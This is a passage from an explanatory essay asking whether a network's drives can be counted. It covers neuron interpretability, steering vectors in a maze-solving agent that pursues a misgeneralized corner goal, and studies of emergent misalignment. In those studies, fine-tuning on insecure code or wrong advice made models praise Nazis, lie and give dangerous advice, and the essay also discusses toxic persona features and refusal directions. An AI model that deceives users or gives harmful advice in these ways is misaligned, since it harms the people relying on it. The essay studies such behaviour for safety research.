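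The approach also assumes part of what Millidge wanted to find out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* assumes that a typical network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, and acknowledges in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The results give this assumption some support, because the decomposition needed only a few parts at a time, which would be impossible if the language model needed every part on every input. But a network can use only a few parts at a time and still be interlocked. For example, no more than four of the baby's five habits were ever active together, yet the row could not be cleanly divided into separate groups.

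### What single neurons do

While some researchers were building better decompositions, others went back to studying individual neurons. A neuron is a single entry in the list of numbers that a layer computes. Most researchers had stopped using neurons as units of analysis because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, in InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated features.

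Opinion began to shift in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) went much further and argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to produce.

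Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata also trained versions of InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved versions.

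This undermines the view that InceptionV1 is hopelessly tangled, but it doesn't refute Millidge's reading of the network as one big circuit. Millidge based that reading on the fact that later features depend on many earlier ones, which can be true even if every neuron has a clear function.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These triggers are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron therefore has two jobs by the context criterion but one by the target criterion, a mismatch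 like the one over the office worker's donut habits.

Researchers on this side of the debate acknowledge that the count depends on what one treats as a single thing. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that at first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection is easy to see if you know this history, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might count two jobs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, likewise note that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as one concept. They prefer to ask what each neuron does in the circuits it takes part in. Most of the neurons they studied had either one role or one that far outweighed the rest.

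Something like feature splitting also happens to neurons. In Cammarata's image networks, a small network may have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars. Here the splitting depends on the size of the network itself, not on the size of a dictionary that a researcher chose afterwards. Anyone who examines a particular network will find the same neurons. They can be counted exactly, but the network's designers set their number before training, so, like the count of forty-six file shards, it isn't evidence of what the network learned.

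It is also unclear how few neurons a model needs at a time. Tigges and colleagues studied a model that sends each piece of text to a few of many "expert" blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those blocks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family, but the number needed rose. The largest Gemma 3 model used about twenty times as many neurons per piece of text as the smallest. Even if individual neurons are easy to read in large models, there are more of them to sort into circuits.

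### From features to shards

A single neuron looks much like a shard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) call it a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed vector, scaled by how active the neuron is, to the network's running total. The toddler's shards had the same form, an activity multiplied by a fixed list of points.

The toddler's choices could not settle whether to describe the toddler with juice and hug shards or with "treat" and "juice-over-hug" shards, but looking at neurons could. If the network has one neuron that adds points for juice and another that adds points for hugs, then the first description matches how the network computes, and the second is only an algebraic rearrangement of the first.

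Under Chan's short definition, each neuron that influences decisions could count as a shard. The count would be exact and enormous, and we would learn little from it about anyone's values. Under Pope and Turner's definition, the features in a list must still be grouped into shards. Ten features can be sorted into non-overlapping groups in 115,975 ways, and we can't determine which of these to choose just from knowing what each feature does.

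The groups may also overlap. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. If a single fact involves many neurons, a taste for juice probably does too. They also found that new behaviour in fine-tuned models reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Two behaviours that trainers added separately could therefore rely on some of the same neurons.

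Features may not combine in a simple way either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards a third, unrelated one. These results show that one direction needn't correspond to one influence, and that testing two influences separately may not reveal their combined effect. However, Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, and a model's own features may behave differently.

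*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) began from a Darwinian picture in which circuits are the units that training preserves or eliminates, and the exact boundaries of each circuit are a detail to fill in later. CarolusRenniusVitellius now thinks those boundaries are the main problem, and suggests working backwards by looking for parts that training selects together.

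Two small networks show why a list of features isn't enough to tell whether circuits are separate. Each has four features: a juice detector, a parent detector, one that promotes reaching for the pouch and one that promotes a hug. In the first network, the juice detector adds 4 points to reaching and the parent detector adds 2 to the hug. The second is the same, except that its juice detector also takes 1 point from the hug. The features are equally clear in both networks, and a list of them would be the same. When juice and a parent are both in view, switching off the juice detector in the first network leaves the hug at 2 points, so the two circuits are separate. In the second, it raises the hug from 1 point to 2, because the juice detector was also affecting the hug.

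## How many shards did researchers find in a maze-solving network?

One way to tell whether two circuits are separate is to change one and see whether the other's effect also changes, as with the juice and parent detectors. Turner's group tried this kind of intervention on a network trained by reinforcement learning to find cheese in mazes. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published the first results in a blog post in March, and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) followed with a paper in October, both titled *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In a comment on the post, Turner wrote that the group had looked for shards "and (I think) found them", but he didn't say how many.

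### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

The group used a network already trained by Di Langosco and colleagues for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a study of agents that stay competent in new surroundings but pursue the wrong goal. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns at every position in an image. It receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and gives probabilities for moving a mouse up, down, left or right, or keeping it still. It has no memory, so the mouse's next move depends only on the current picture and chance.

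The mouse always starts in the bottom left corner. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right five-by-five block of squares. Reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Training lasted 200 million steps, and by the end the mouse found the cheese in nearly every episode.

When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner. In one maze, the mouse was only three squares from the cheese but went to the corner. During training, going to the corner would not have been enough, because the cheese could be on any free square in the block, so the network had to learn something about cheese as well.

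Di Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen such networks, with blocks of different sizes. In one, the block was a single square, so the cheese was always exactly in the corner. That network learned to go to the corner and never went out of its way for cheese.

### When does the mouse go for the cheese?

In most mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training block. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right that often.

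Three distances were used to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese, and the prediction was right 82.4% of the time. The distances were the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between the same two squares, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right corner. The greater each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese.

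An effect of straight-line distance to the cheese would be surprising, because the mouse can't walk through walls. An agent that gave the cheese and the corner fixed values, and discounted rewards that took longer to reach, would only need to know the number of steps to each. Grietzer and Turner (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, think the effect may favour a description in terms of shards, with influences that grow stronger in situations like those where the agent was rewarded before.

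Grietzer and Turner acknowledge that the evidence for this effect is weak. The number of steps and the straight-line distance are highly correlated (0.886), which makes their effects hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, leaving out the straight-line distance didn't reduce accuracy. Grietzer and Turner also sketch a utility function that might explain the other two effects. The mouse gains a little utility each turn for being near the corner and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, and it doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. They doubt that this function would predict the mouse's behaviour well, but they hadn't tested it, so a single scale of preference remained a possible explanation.

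A count by context depends on whether the pull of the cheese fades gradually or stops at some distance. Grietzer and Turner describe the effect as smooth, "without rapid jumps or thresholding". But their method, logistic regression, fits a smooth curve to any data. Averaging over thousands of mazes can also hide jumps. If the cheese abruptly stopped attracting the mouse at three squares in one maze and at six in another, the mouse's overall success rate would still fall gradually with distance.

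*Exploring shard-like behavior* (2024) tested this more directly in a 15-by-15 maze with no inner walls. Cheese strongly changed the mouse's preferred direction nearby but had little effect further away. Its effect on activations in the later layers had mostly faded by about four squares away diagonally. This drop-off looks more like a boundary, but the network was trained only in mazes with walls, so its behaviour without them may be unusual.

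### Eleven channels

A convolutional layer outputs channels, each a grid of numbers laid out roughly like a map of the maze. About halfway through this network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive numbers where the cheese was and negative numbers elsewhere. The researchers then looked through all 128 channels while moving the cheese and found eleven that visibly tracked it.

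To check what these channels contribute, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with those from a different maze while the rest of the network processed the original one. The swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels evidently carry information about where the cheese is. They also carry something else, because some actions changed even when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

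The difference is smaller on another measure. Averaged over every free square in thirty mazes, swapping the eleven channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. Swapping eleven other channels chosen at random changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%. Turner found these results a bit weaker than expected, though averaging over all squares may dilute large changes at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

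The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, as if there were cheese there. This worked best for targets near the route to the top right corner and often failed for others.

To compare interventions, they calculated the probability of each correct step on the shortest path to a target and took the geometric mean, so that long paths didn't automatically score worse than short ones. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. This difference compounds with each step. On a ten-step path with the same probability at each step, the mouse's chance of walking straight to the target would rise from 1.3% to 2.6%.

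Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit. Mini and colleagues take this to suggest that the network has cheese-seeking circuits they hadn't found. Alternatively, raising one number per channel may not closely reproduce what real cheese does to the same eleven channels.

The eleven channels don't all do the same thing. For some tests, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues used only the seven they called effective. Editing channel 88 has almost the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 seems to work only in certain parts of the maze. They also mention evidence that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. They think the circuits that these channels activate are "subshards" of a cheese-shard.

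### Subtracting cheese, adding the corner

The researchers also made larger changes using steering vectors. To get a "cheese vector", they ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set of activations from the first. If a network had only two activations, and they were (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). The real vector has 32,768 entries. They computed it with the mouse at its starting square, then subtracted it from the network's activations wherever the mouse went.

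In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. It mostly went towards the top right instead. But adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go towards the cheese.

*Maze-solving agents* (Turner, 2023) describes a second vector, for the top right corner. Grietzer had noticed that the corner attracts the mouse more when an open path leads all the way into it. Turner therefore subtracted the activations for a maze without such a path from the activations for the same maze with one. Adding the resulting vector sent the mouse to the corner in a range of mazes, including some where it would otherwise have stopped at a dead end lower down. Subtracting the vector had almost no effect, and Turner didn't know why.

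If the researchers both subtract the cheese vector and add the top-right vector, the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner. Turner calls the two effects roughly additive. The cheese vector also works on all the other networks in which the mouse ever goes out of its way for cheese, although the result is unclear for the one with a two-by-two block.

This comes close to showing that the network has more than one shard, since two influences might count as separate shards if they can change independently. The researchers could weaken the cheese's pull without removing the corner's, and could strengthen the corner's pull while suppressing the cheese's. But they couldn't weaken the corner's pull while leaving the cheese's intact. The cheese also attracts the mouse more when it is nearer the corner, so the two influences may share some circuits.

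### A belief or a motive?

Grietzer suggested that subtracting the cheese vector stops the network from detecting cheese in one place. This would explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the network already detects the cheese. It also predicts that a vector from one maze will work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place. The researchers found that the vector does transfer, as long as the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, the mouse then behaved exactly as it did without cheese, though in a few it behaved differently.

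A commenter on the first write-up objected to calling channel 55 part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". The channel might encode a belief about where the cheese is. Changing an agent's beliefs can change where it goes without changing its motivation, just as hiding biscuits from someone doesn't make them like biscuits less.

Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place, normally the cheese's location. The signal about where the cheese is belongs to that part. Turner added that any motivation must eventually consist of simple operations that don't look like motivation, so someone who finds one of these pieces will naturally wonder where the motivation is.

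The commenter agreed with this but doubted that changing a more intelligent agent's beliefs could reliably control it, for instance by making it pet every cat in the area. The commenter would reserve the word "values" for parts that do allow that kind of control. Turner agreed that such control wasn't practical here and was more interested in how motivations are built.

Turner's reply reasonably defends the word "motivation", but the objection still matters for counting shards. Suppose someone has written a friend's address in eleven notebooks. Changing one copy might send them to the wrong house, but they don't have eleven reasons to visit. Similarly, the eleven channels might be eleven copies of the same information, all used by one circuit.

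Grietzer's view, given in reply to the commenter, was that each channel starts a slightly different computation, which favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions. If so, there are several influences rather than copies of one signal. The differences between channels 42 and 55 support this, but the researchers said they didn't yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the channels.

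*Exploring shard-like behavior* found that the network can represent cheese even when the cheese has little effect on the mouse's behaviour. Simple classifiers could detect from the activations whether an otherwise empty maze contained cheese, with perfect accuracy at most layers and about 90% accuracy at the output. The data included positions where the mouse was too far away for the cheese to affect its behaviour much. Finding where a network represents cheese therefore doesn't identify the circuits that make it go for cheese.

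### Up, right or the corner?

Closer to the output, circuits for cheese are harder to separate from circuits for the corner. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examined the last convolutional layer of the same network and found channels that correspond to directions. High activity in channel 121 means "go up", and high activity in channel 73 means "go right".

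When the cheese was in its usual block, following these channels almost always led the mouse to it. When the cheese was elsewhere and channel 73 was highly active at the decision square, the mouse still went right in 98% of mazes. Going right led toward the cheese in about a third of them and toward the corner in about two-thirds. Sorting channels by target would put channel 73 in the cheese-shard in some mazes and in the corner-shard in others.

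The channels do influence the mouse. In an experiment with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up is rarely useful, switching off channel 121 raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization* proposes that many components each push the network toward an action, and that the final layers add up these pushes. A commenter recognised this as shard theory's picture of a network, and the post's author agreed. But if the components are shards, they are "up" and "right" shards, not the cheese and corner shards that Turner's group described. The results would also fit Millidge's third possibility, in which a network has separate circuits for perception but shared machinery for action.

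The corner may not be a single target either, since a mouse that simply liked going up and right would often end up there. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. In a maze without cheese, the network gave a probability of over 80% to going up. In another maze, where the mouse could go up or step left towards the corner, it gave 96% to going left. That suggests the network finds a route to the corner, at least in this one maze.

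However, *Exploring shard-like behavior* reports that when both walls and cheese were removed, the mouse clearly preferred the top right only near the edges and corners. In the middle, its preferred direction looked arbitrary. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues had also found mazes in which the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner. They had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed these mazes as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and described the network's goals as "richer" than these two.

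### One shard, two or eleven?

The same network gives different numbers depending on what one counts.

| What one counts | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of reinforcement event | 1 | Every reward came from reaching cheese near the top right corner |
| Targets | 2, perhaps more | The mouse usually goes to the cheese or the corner, but occasionally to neither |
| Channels that track the cheese | 11, or 7 | Eleven visibly track it, and the researchers called seven of them effective |
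| Directions in the last convolutional layer | 4 | Different channels push the mouse up, down, left or right |
| Activating contexts | No definite number | The pull of the cheese varies with several distances |

Turner's group separates a "cheese shard" from a "top-right corner shard" by target, although Pope and Turner rejected the target criterion in favour of history. Turner, Grietzer and colleagues note that only cheese ever produced a reward. By the history criterion, the attractions to cheese and to the corner are therefore plausibly parts of one shard, like the tendencies to go right and to go towards red in Turner's imagined agent.

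Counting by history could also give two shards if we split the reinforced behaviour into the moves that brought the mouse across the maze to the top right block and the last few moves to the cheese. But a single reward at the end of the episode reinforced both sets of moves, so this division depends on the moves, not on any difference between rewards.

The figure of eleven is also less definite than it sounds. The researchers chose the channels by eye, at one layer, and expected to have missed other circuits. The network's designers had given that layer 128 channels. A version with a quarter as many channels in each layer, and so only 32 in that one, also learned to reach the cheese every time. If it solved the mazes in much the same way, it presumably had fewer cheese-tracking channels but no fewer goals.

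Mini and colleagues give no count of shards. They conclude that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals" and that its representations of them are redundant and distributed. Redundancy makes circuits hard to count by removing them, as with the robot that had two circuits, each sufficient for picking up trash. In one maze, the mouse would still go to the cheese with sixteen of the direction channels that seemed most important there switched off.

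The number of targets does depend on the training. When the cheese was always on the corner square, the network learned to go to the corner and ignored the cheese. When the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five block, both the cheese and the corner attracted the mouse. A commenter on *Behavioural statistics* predicted that a slightly better training process would produce an agent that simply finds the cheese. Turner disagreed, because even the network trained with a fifteen-by-fifteen block, which covers the whole of many mazes, sometimes went to the top right.

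They also discussed using a stronger learning algorithm, DreamerV3, to train an agent on the same mazes. The commenter would have bet at even odds that this agent would reach the cheese more than 90% of the time in new mazes, while Turner would have been somewhat surprised if it did. That result would suggest that the second target was left over from imperfect learning and that better training removes it.

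### Agents with more goals

If each goal had its own set of channels, one could count an agent's goals by sorting its channels. Heist, a game from the same collection as the mazes, provides a test. The agent has to collect a blue key, a green key, a red key and a gem, in that order. Researchers trained a small network on the game and found that the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different strengths.

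They then removed the locks and put each object in its own arm of a cross-shaped maze. The agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went to the green key first 94% of the time.

Strongly negative activations seem to mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. Adding a constant to them may therefore make the network behave as if it were further along in the game. Setting the activations in one region to zero made the agent avoid that region, whichever object was there. The network has four targets, but its channels don't form four matching groups, and a sparse autoencoder didn't separate the objects either.

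*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) looked for goals in the parameters instead. It studied a transformer with about 5 million parameters that had learned to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Simple classifiers could predict the agent's next achievement from its activations, but they did equally well from the raw description of the scene, so the activations provided no evidence of an explicit goal.

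The author then trained copies of the agent further with new rewards, for example only for killing cows or only for gathering coal, and transplanted each copy's most-changed parameters into the original agent. Between 500 and 50,000 parameters were enough for the original to match the copy at the new task. Transplanting the parameters for two tasks together usually made the agent pursue both.

The author compares this to strengthening individual shards, since the parameters seem to control immediate reactions rather than long-term plans. There were twelve sets of parameters, but only because the author had chosen twelve rewards. Some sets also overlapped. Those for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, for instance, shared many parameters, presumably because both tasks require exploration and combat. Counting the sets would again require a rule for how much two can share before they count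 as one.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran an experiment close to Turner's thought experiment about the red exit. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained some of them again with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

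Training did not require the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together. Yet when each object had a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which of two objects that agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, averaged over 108 agents. Shape usually affected the choice more than colour did, and preferences from the first round often persisted through the second.

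The order of training also mattered. When the two objects shared a colour or shape, reversing the rounds could significantly change the agent's final preferences. A list of an agent's rewards without their order would therefore not be enough to work out its preferences, which makes it even harder to infer shards from reinforcement history.

These results fit the idea that an agent can have separate attractions to a colour and to a shape after pursuing only one kind of object, but they also fit a single scale of preference. Suppose an agent gives 2 points to a cross and 1 point to anything red. A red cross then scores 3, a black cross 2, a red ring 1 and a black ring 0. In Brown and Young's formula, the probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores, so the agent would choose the black cross over the red ring 73% of the time. Someone who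 saw only the agent's choices could describe them with two attractions or with one ranking of four objects.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training, using a few hidden variables that change as training proceeds. The model predicts well, but we can't infer how many values the agents have from the number of variables. They wanted a small set that people could interpret, and they point out that one could instead use every parameter in the network.

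## Can the drives of a language model be counted?

People call language models helpful, flattering, cautious or deceitful, but each word may not name a separate influence inside the model. The maze network's supposed goals at least had locations in the maze, whereas a language model's drives have only names, and anyone can add a name or merge two.

Most of the relevant research comes from people who study AI safety and the inner workings of language models. They write about "personas", "features" and "directions" rather than shards, but several groups have addressed the question of counting by asking whether the same bad behaviour has one influence behind it or many.

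### How bad code leads to bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice as examples. Researchers call this spread from a narrow lesson to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

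How often misaligned answers appear depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found them in 20% of samples for eight selected questions, but in 6% for 48 questions they had registered in advance. Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for it, such as teaching a security course. That model mostly behaved well on the standard questions, so learning to write flawed code doesn't by itself cause the wider change.

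Training a model to write insecure code also made it misbehave in other ways. If the model had a separate drive for each behaviour, the training should have strengthened only the drive to write insecure code. Either one influence causes all the misbehaviour, or the training strengthened several influences at once.

### One direction or ten features?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a single direction that seemed to cause the misbehaviour. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), Soligo's team subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on its good answers from its average activations on its bad ones. Adding the resulting vector to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing that direction from many different misaligned models made them behave better.

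The transfer between models is good evidence that they have something in common. But subtracting one average from another always gives one vector, however many influences contributed to it. Suppose half of a model's bad answers are menacing, with activations (2, 0), and half are sarcastic, with activations (0, 2), while its good answers have activations (0, 0). The difference between the averages is (1, 1). Adding this vector increases both menace and sarcasm, and removing its direction reduces each from 2 to 1, although the model has a separate number for each. Soligo and colleagues also found separate vectors for specific kinds of misalignment, as one would expect if the general vector were partly an average.

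Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. To look for features behind the bad behaviour, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activations before and after this training, on 44 questions that might draw out such behaviour. They picked the thousand features whose activity had risen most and added each in turn to the original GPT-4o. They kept the ten that produced the most misbehaviour with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

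The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others concern sarcasm or satire, and one concerns scathing reviews. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that training on bad answers amplifies the characters who would give them.

The count of ten depends on how many candidates the team tested and where they stopped, so it isn't the number of bad drives in GPT-4o. A smaller dictionary might also have merged some of the sarcasm features. The ten vectors are more similar to each other than random vectors are, but they aren't equivalent.

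The features' effects are better evidence that there is more than one influence. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, while adding a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. The training data also affected which features became active. Training on obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. Training on subtly wrong advice activated a feature for understatement instead. No trained model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature, so the influences seem to combine in different proportions.

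Most of this training consisted of example answers to imitate, whereas shard theory is about reinforcement. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement, rewarding another OpenAI model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. It became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar mixture in four open models. Features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active after bad training, and features for safety and for being an assistant became less active. Adding a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. This shows how strong one feature can be, but not how many there are, because several features might each be enough on their own, as either of the robot's two trash-collecting circuits was enough to make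 it pick up trash.

### Do different lessons strengthen the same thing?

If a single drive causes emergent misalignment, training on bad code and training on bad medical advice should both strengthen it. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested this in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, using Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They used four training sets: insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each set, they found the direction that separates a trained model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones. They then measured how similar these directions were, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same).

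| Training sets compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Code and code, from separate training runs | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Code and medicine | 0.27 |
| Medicine and finance | 0.12 |
| Code and sports | 0.11 |
| Medicine and sports | 0.10 |
| Finance and sports | 0.04 |
| Code and finance | 0.03 |

Repeated runs on the same data differ much less than runs on different data, so any cut-off from about 0.3 to 0.75 gives four directions, one for each training set. But a fifth direction might have appeared if Drake and Eberstadt had added a fifth training set, such as one of bad legal advice.

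The gap also depends on how one measures similarity. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, whatever the text is about, and this can make unrelated vectors look alike. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98. If activations generally vary ten times as much in the first number as in the second, it makes sense to divide the first number by ten. That gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. Drake and Eberstadt applied a correction of this kind, called whitening, to all the figures in the table. Without it, the similarity of the finance and sports directions is 0.57 instead of 0.04.

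Drake and Eberstadt also tried removing directions from a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the medical direction cut the share of misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, but removing the code direction didn't get rid of the misbehaviour. This is stronger evidence for separate influences than low similarity is, because it shows that removing one direction can leave the other's effect in place. They conclude that the persona is a "structured, partially shared subspace", meaning a group of related directions with some common component.

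Nadaf studied another Qwen2.5 model and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, describing the structure found there as "one object". Nadaf ran the model on identical answers preceded by an instruction describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. Doing this in four subject areas gave four four-dimensional subspaces. The overlap between them averaged 0.51, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Nadaf then removed the shared part from the model's activations throughout training on bad data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data.

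The large overlap is less surprising given that Nadaf asked for the same contrast, reckless against cautious, in every subject. Subspaces for writing style, made in the same way, overlapped even more, at 0.80. Nadaf points out that a contrast such as formal against casual looks much the same in any subject. Nadaf also shows that most of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace, so the persona subspace isn't just about style, but it could still contain more than one influence.

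The two removal experiments may be compatible. Drake and Eberstadt removed a single direction from a finished model, while Nadaf removed a subspace of several dimensions during training, and such a subspace contains many directions. If the code, medical, financial and sports directions all lay partly in Nadaf's subspace, removing the whole subspace would weaken all of them, while removing one direction would leave most of the others in place. "One object" and "four directions" could then both be correct, because the first counts subspaces and the second counts directions.

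A model's behaviour can also differ from how it describes itself. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that gave harmful answers, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned. A single "villain" drive that controlled both behaviour and self-description wouldn't easily explain the models that described themselves as aligned.

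Influences might also be too unstable to count. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once, but the effect depended largely on differences in the length of the answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured misalignment can shift substantially when different judges score the same answers. It tracks eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, which should make comparisons more informative, but the researchers chose the categories.

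### A vector for every name

Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find a direction, which they call a persona vector, for almost any character trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The procedure subtracts the average activations for responses that don't show the trait from the average for responses that do. Someone can then add the resulting vector to strengthen the trait, subtract it to weaken the trait, or track how active it is while the model runs.

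The method is useful, but it produces one vector for each trait someone asks about. Asking for "rude" and "tactless" gives two vectors even if one influence makes a model both, but asking for "unpleasant" gives only one, even if the model's rudeness and cruelty have separate causes.

The textbook describes a later study that extracted ten vectors for the Big Five, a standard list of five dimensions of human personality. Each vector represents one end of a dimension, such as introverted or extraverted. If the two ends of each dimension were exact opposites inside the model, five directions would be enough, because each could be used forwards or backwards; otherwise there could be as many as ten. Neither number would be a count of the model's traits, because psychologists chose the five dimensions to describe people.

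Measuring how much the vectors overlap can remove some duplicates. Suppose the vectors for "rude", "cruel" and "unpleasant" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third is the sum of the first two, so two independent directions are enough to represent all three traits. But, as with the toddler's juice and hug shards, that doesn't settle which two to use. Nadaf's model also limits the count, because it represents each fragment of text with 5,120 numbers at each layer. There can't be more than 5,120 independent directions at a layer, however many traits someone names.

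Refusal is a similar case. Researchers first described it as a single direction, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) later found distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal, along with a shared core.

One could instead prompt a model to play many characters and measure how many dimensions they mainly vary along. A common formula divides the square of the total variance by the sum of the squared variances along each direction. Three directions with a variance of 4 each give 3 effective dimensions, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4. This formula needs no cut-off for which directions count, but the result may not be a whole number and depends on which characters one includes.

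*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that such a number can fall with training. After harmful training, the differences between the characters Qwen3-235B could play were concentrated along fewer effective dimensions. The misaligned models also gave more extreme ratings when they answered questionnaires in character. However, the number of dimensions measures how well a model tells characters apart, and a model can represent a character's drives without acting on them.

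### Dispositions that stay where they were trained

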